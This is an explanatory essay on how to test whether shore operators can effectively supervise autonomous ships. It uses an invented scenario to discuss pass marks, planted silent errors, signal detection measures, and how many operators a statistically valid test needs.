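Testing human oversight takes money, time and research expertise. To show with 95% confidence that operators catch at least nine in ten of the boats a system misses, a test would need 29 different operators, all of whom catch one. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often to repeat a test, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Results may also not carry over between contexts. They suggest that meta-analyses could inform the requirements, so that each company would not have to start from scratch. But the 2014 meta-analysis of automation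 experiments found only nine that measured return-to-manual performance, so there may be few studies to pool.

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its design afterwards as the best possible. Setting the criteria before the test, as NUREG-0711 recommends, makes this considerably harder. This requires only a written statement of what would count as failure, not a large experiment.

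One suggestion is to start with a checklist and run an experiment if the result is not clear enough. But dangerous cases may look clear on a checklist, as the Ford's would have. It would be better to decide whether to run an experiment based on the consequences of a missed error. If the supervisor is the only protection against a fatal failure that raises no alarm, the applicant should have to test her with such a failure, however complete the checklist looks. A checklist may be enough for a function that warns her reliably and can wait for her response. Flag states could already work this way, because the MASS Code makes the level of detail in an approval proportional to the ship's complexity, novelty and risk.

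Companies could also share some of the cost of testing. A test of one control room design and software version could support the approval of several ships that use both. But it would not show that an operator who can cope with three ships can cope with six, and a company that wants to save on staff will be keen to give each operator more ships.

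## Designing a test of a human supervisor

Suppose the company that runs ship four gives up on six ships per operator and applies to have each operator supervise three. It has to convince a flag state that three is safe. The test described here is an illustration with invented ships, operators and pass marks, and nobody has run it.

### Three standards of effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Their three standards are handover, error detection and synergy. Handover requires the operator to know enough about the situation to take over safely. Error detection depends partly on how easy the error is to detect and whether any available intervention would work. Synergy, the most demanding, requires the operator to override the system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right.

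The test team writes down a pass mark for each standard before it tests anyone:

- When the software shuts down with an alarm, the operator has the ship on a safe course within three minutes.
- Operators miss fewer than 10% of the errors that raise no alarm.
- The operator and the software together do less harm than the software alone.

The last mark is easier to meet than full synergy, which would also require the pair to beat an operator working without software. Nobody could steer three ships by hand at once, so the flag state would learn very little from that comparison. Comparing the pair with the software alone takes little effort, because the team can run the same simulated encounters with nobody at the desk.

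What the operator adds depends on whether she catches the things the software misses. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a person and an AI system jointly detect a problem, and how strongly their errors are correlated. The chance that both miss a boat is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{software misses}) \times P(\text{operator misses} \mid \text{software misses})$$

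Suppose the software misses 5% of small boats and the operator, working alone, would miss 20%. If their errors are independent, 1% of boats get past both. But if the software mostly misses grey boats in rain at dusk, she may miss 60% of the boats it misses, and 3% get past both. According to the paper, the errors of an AI system that only advises or audits are largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention. That is plausible for lapses, but a grey boat on a grey sea is hard for both the software and a person to see in the same camera picture, so the team has to test her on boats the software actually misses.

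### What the software leaves to the operator

The team next lists each task the software does on each ship, with its stage and level of automation, and works out what is left for the operator to do. In this version, the company has lowered collision avoidance from level 7 to level 6, so she sees each plan before the ship acts on it.

| Function | What the software does | Stage and level | What the operator has to do |
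|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic detection | Finds and tracks other vessels | Acquisition and analysis, high | Notice vessels it has missed |
| Collision avoidance | Shows a manoeuvre for two minutes, then carries it out unless she vetoes it | Decision and action, level 6 | Judge the plan in time |
| Position fixing | Works out the position from satellite signals | Acquisition and analysis, high | Compare the position with the radar picture of the coast |
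| Engine control | Changes generators after five minutes unless she vetoes it, and sends alerts | Decision and action, level 6 | Respond to alerts |

The last column describes the job that the test has to cover, and the company has to tell the operator that this job is hers. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a backup operator, who evaluates the navigational information and decides whether to take over, from a passive-control operator, who stands by until the system asks for help. If the company has hired her for the passive role, she can miss the wooden fishing boat without having done anything wrong, and the miss would then show a fault in the job description.

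Writing the arrangement down can expose other gaps. When Gaube and colleagues tried a similar template on a hiring system, they found that the two people sharing oversight might each leave a decision to the other. The shore operator and the colleague who helps when two alarms overlap could easily do the same, so the team records who is responsible for each ship, and from what moment.

### Choosing the failures

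The test needs at least three kinds of event, because an operator can be good at one and poor at another.

One event tests the handover. The software on ship four suddenly shuts down with an alarm while the ship is crossing a ferry route, and the operator has to take over.

The test can also include a silent error, which the software does not report. For example, a wooden boat appears in the camera picture but not on the chart, and the software's plan takes the ship towards it. The software's estimate of the ship's position can also drift slowly away from the true position. The team should use several versions, since an operator who has learned to look for unmarked boats may still accept a wrong position.

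The third event is a correct but odd manoeuvre. Ship four slows down for a tanker. Most officers would turn to starboard, but here a turn would take the ship towards a shoal, so the operator should not intervene.

The order of the tests also matters. Each operator first works an ordinary four-hour watch in the simulator, with one silent error near the end that she hasn't been told to expect. Over the next two days, she judges the ship's plan in each of 100 shorter encounters. The plan is wrong in 10 of them. The long watch tests her with a single realistic surprise, while the shorter encounters give enough decisions to measure how well she tells good plans from bad ones.

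### Choosing the measures

The simulator logs when the first sign of trouble became visible, when the supervisor acted, what she did, and how close the ship came to danger. She passes or fails based on this log. The other measures help explain the result.

The team can measure situation awareness with SAGAT, but only in the shorter encounters, because its questions could prepare her for the surprise in the long watch. It can measure workload by asking her for one rating every half hour, and trust by having her fill in the three-statement form before and after the surprise. She should fill in the form separately for open water and fishing grounds, so the team can see whether her trust differs between them as the software's performance does.

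Gaube and colleagues list preconditions for monitoring and intervention, which the team can use to diagnose a miss:

- Was the information available, or was the boat invisible in the camera picture until too late?
- Did she detect it?
- Did she interpret it correctly, or take the boat for a wave?
- Was she able to act, with the necessary skill, authority and willingness?
- Was there still an intervention that would have worked?

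Training might help with interpretation, but it would do nothing about a boat that no camera showed.

### Two operators who look different

An operator could catch every wrong plan by stopping every plan, so the share of errors she catches does not show how well she recognises them. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates her ability to tell wrong plans from sound ones from her general readiness to intervene. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who look for errors in AI outputs.

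In this framework, every plan gives the operator some impression of danger, from faint to strong. Wrong plans give a stronger impression on average, but some look harmless and some sound plans look alarming. She intervenes when the impression is stronger than a threshold, called the criterion. Her sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions from wrong and sound plans, in standard deviations. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the usual formulas:

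$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

Here $H$ is the share of wrong plans in which she intervenes, and $F$ is the share of sound plans in which she intervenes. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.8)$ is 0.84. A criterion $c$ of 0 is neutral, and a positive one means she is reluctant to intervene.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
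|---|---|---|
| Interventions in the 10 wrong plans | 8 | 5 |
| Interventions in the 90 sound plans | 9 | 2 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 89 | 93 |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Criterion, $c$ | 0.2 | 1.0 |

For A, $z(0.8)$ is 0.84 and $z(0.1)$ is −1.28, which gives a $d'$ of 2.12 and a $c$ of 0.22. B's figures come from $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.022) = -2.01$.

A and B tell good plans from bad almost equally well, but B leaves more decisions to the ship. As a result, A looks much better if the team counts only the errors each operator caught, and B looks better if the team counts correct decisions. An operator with low sensitivity needs better information or training, while B may only need a different instruction about when to step in.

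The software alone would have made 10 errors. Of the 100 encounters, 11 go wrong with A and 7 with B. If all errors were equally bad, A would fail the third pass mark.

Ten wrong plans per operator are too few for precise figures. Each $d'$ has a margin of error of about one unit either way, so the test could easily miss a real difference in sensitivity. The formulas also assume that an operator's impressions vary equally for sound and wrong plans, and they give infinite values if an operator never intervenes needlessly, because $z(0)$ is infinite. Wixted's correction replaces the zero with half an intervention, which makes the rate 0.5/90 here.

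The team also has to decide beforehand which plans are wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that detecting unfair outputs requires choosing a standard of fairness. Judging a ship's manoeuvre is less contentious, but two experienced captains may still disagree about a turn that breaks a rule but passes safely. The team could have several captains judge all the plans in advance and drop any they disagree on.

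Claims that operators get worse during a watch need similar care. If B catches fewer errors in the fourth hour, she may have become less able to recognise them (lower sensitivity) or more reluctant to act (a stricter criterion). Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that needless interventions would normally distinguish the two, since they become more frequent in the first case and less frequent in the second. But if an operator already hardly ever intervenes needlessly, a drop would be too small to detect, so the team could not tell which had happened.

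### Why a trust score would miss the difference

A and B might both rate their trust in the software at 5 out of 7. B may intervene less because her last employer complained about delays, or because she worries about neglecting the other two ships, and neither reason has much to do with trust. Even if B scored higher, her score could not show whether she recognises a wrong plan.

In the mine-hunting experiment by Knocton and colleagues, the detection system had a $d'$ of 2.0 at both settings, but its false-alarm rate differed. Trust scores did not differ significantly between the settings, so a team that collected only those scores would have missed the shift in the uninformed participants' readiness to report mines.

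Trust ratings are still useful alongside the log. If B lets wrong plans through among fishing boats and rates her trust in the software as high there as in open water, the team has some reason to suspect overtrust and can show her the software's record in both places.

### Setting the right criterion

The better operator depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A misses three fewer errors than B but intervenes needlessly seven more times, so A does less harm overall if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a needless intervention. At sea, a collision is usually far more than 2.3 times as harmful. But a needless intervention uses a little fuel and also keeps the operator from watching the other two ships while she is busy with ship four.

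Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, calculate the average value of a criterion from the frequency and payoff of each possible outcome. If correct decisions cost nothing and impressions vary equally for both kinds of plan, the criterion with the lowest average cost is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{1-b}{b}\times\frac{C_F}{C_M}\right)$$

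where $b$ is the share of plans that are wrong, $C_F$ is the cost of a needless intervention, and $C_M$ is the cost of a miss.

With a $d'$ of 2.1 and the test's rate of one wrong plan in ten, the best criterion is about 1.0 if a miss is as bad as stopping a sound plan, which is where B is. If a miss is nine times as bad, the best criterion is 0, and A is close to right. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the best criterion is about −1.1, and the operator should stop more than half of all sound plans.

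That last answer would be wrong for a real ship, where the software is wrong far less often. If one plan in 1,000 is wrong and a miss still costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion is about 1.1. B's reluctance, which looks dangerous in the test, would then be about right on the ship. To find the proper criterion, the team therefore has to estimate the error rate and the costs in service rather than rely on the test results. It also has to tell operators which conditions to assume.

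Telling operators to change their criterion may not be enough because, according to Lynn and colleagues, people do not easily adapt it to the payoffs in such tasks. If even the best available criterion lets too many errors through, new instructions cannot solve the problem. The company would have to raise sensitivity, for instance with a better camera picture or fewer ships per operator.

### How many operators the test needs

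The second pass mark says that operators miss fewer than 10% of silent errors. If they really missed 10%, the chance that they would catch $n$ independent errors in a row is $0.9^n$. To reject that possibility with 95% confidence, the team needs

$$0.9^n \le 0.05$$

The smallest $n$ that satisfies this is 29, since $0.9^{28}$ is 0.052 and $0.9^{29}$ is 0.047. So the test needs 29 errors, and the supervisor must catch all of them. The number needed is about three divided by the miss rate, and for a limit of 1% it rises to 299. The same arithmetic makes road tests of self-driving cars so long. According to the University of York, showing that a car averages 3.85 million kilometres between collisions would take 11.6 million kilometres without one.

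If only an operator's first silent error is a true surprise, a test with 29 errors needs 29 operators, and they cannot discuss the test with each other beforehand. Staffing one desk around the clock takes only about five operators, so the company almost certainly does not employ enough people for its own test.

Good operators may also fail the test. If their true miss rate is 5%, well within the limit, the chance that all 29 catch the error is only 23%, and at a true rate of 1% it is 75%. The team could allow one miss and test 46 operators, which raises the chance of passing at a 1% miss rate to 92%. It must choose between these rules before the test, because adding 17 people after someone has missed the error would make the confidence figure meaningless.

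Giving each operator several errors helps less than it seems to. Results from the same person tend to resemble each other, and with $k$ operators, $m$ errors each and a correlation $\rho$ between one person's results, the effective number of errors is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If ten operators each face four errors, and the correlation between the same operator's responses is 0.3, the test provides about as much information as 21 independent errors. Operators would also expect the last three errors after seeing the first. Several companies with the same type of control room and the same software could better reach 29 by pooling their operators.

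### Planting faults during real work

A company could also spread surprise tests over months of ordinary work. Airport security does something like this with threat image projection, in which software inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that it gives screeners practice and feedback they would otherwise lack because real threats are so rare. At many airports, EU rules require screeners to retrain and pass a test before they resume work if they catch too few of these images.

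The images do not always look real. Fifty-one professional screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34% contained an artefact, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on a small purse. Screeners may learn to spot the artefacts, and their hit rate would then overstate how well they find real weapons. The hit rate also leaves out false alarms, so a screener can raise it by stopping more bags.

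On ship four, a test program could remove the mark of a real boat from the operator's chart and show her a false plan that doesn't account for it. The ship's software would still track the boat and avoid it. The camera picture would look natural because the boat is really there. The program would end the test as soon as she acted or, if she didn't, while the boat was still several miles away.

Planting faults has serious drawbacks. For some minutes the operator has false information about a real ship, and she may have to rely on it if the software fails during that time. A planted fault on ship four also takes her attention from the other two ships. Once she knows that the company plants faults, she may mistake a real one for a test and respond less urgently. Planted faults also make failures more frequent, which is good for practice but makes the results less representative. A company should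 probably begin with ships that still have a crew aboard and limit the tests to open water.

A test can also cause a real fault while somebody is ready to correct it. Witt, Raisch and colleagues describe such a test, run by BMW on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*. Twenty people drove a car that simulated hands-free driving. A safety driver in the passenger seat, who had separate pedals, twice made the car drift out of its lane, first with a warning and then without one. Every driver steered back. The 18 drivers with usable video reacted within about 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, and more slowly without the warning. Eight of them later said that the system was responsible for the driving, even though they had also reacted quickly.

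The safety drivers triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive and traffic was light. This kept everyone safe, but the test could only measure how well attentive people correct a fault, not how often they stop paying attention. An officer aboard ship four could provide the same protection in a sea trial, but the trial would have much the same limitation.

### What would make the result invalid

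Even with enough operators and good measures, several design choices could make the result useless for approval:

- **The failures are too frequent.** According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people find fewer targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, because they become more reluctant to report a target. If A's criterion moved from 0.2 in the test to 1.0 at work, she would catch about 52% of errors instead of 80%. Her sensitivity might carry over better, since *XRIndex*, a study of X-ray screening, notes that the frequency of targets appears to affect the criterion and not $d'$. But it also warns that long vigils may work differently, and a watch ashore is closer to a vigil. The long watch with a single error is therefore the better guide to how many errors operators will miss.
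- **The system is never wrong, or always wrong.** If every plan is sound, an operator who has stopped looking gets a perfect score. If every plan is wrong, so does one who stops everything. Wixted makes the same point about a memory test that contains only faces the participant has seen before, where answering "yes" every time looks like perfect memory. The test needs both kinds of plan, and the sound ones should include some that look odd.
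- **Students take the place of professionals.** *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites evidence of complacency in both experts and novices, so students can help to find a bad display before the main test. They cannot show that the company's operators meet the pass mark. They have different skills, and nobody will ask them to explain a needless turn to the captain, which could make them readier to intervene.
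- **The software changes after the test.** An update could introduce errors that operators have never seen. Even an improvement could be a problem, because operators who meet fewer errors may become more reluctant to act on those that remain. To decide whether a new test is necessary, the team can first run the recorded encounters through the new version. If it makes the same plans and shows them in the same way, the old result can probably stand. If its errors or its display have changed, the company needs new operators for a new test, because the first 29 already know about the boat.
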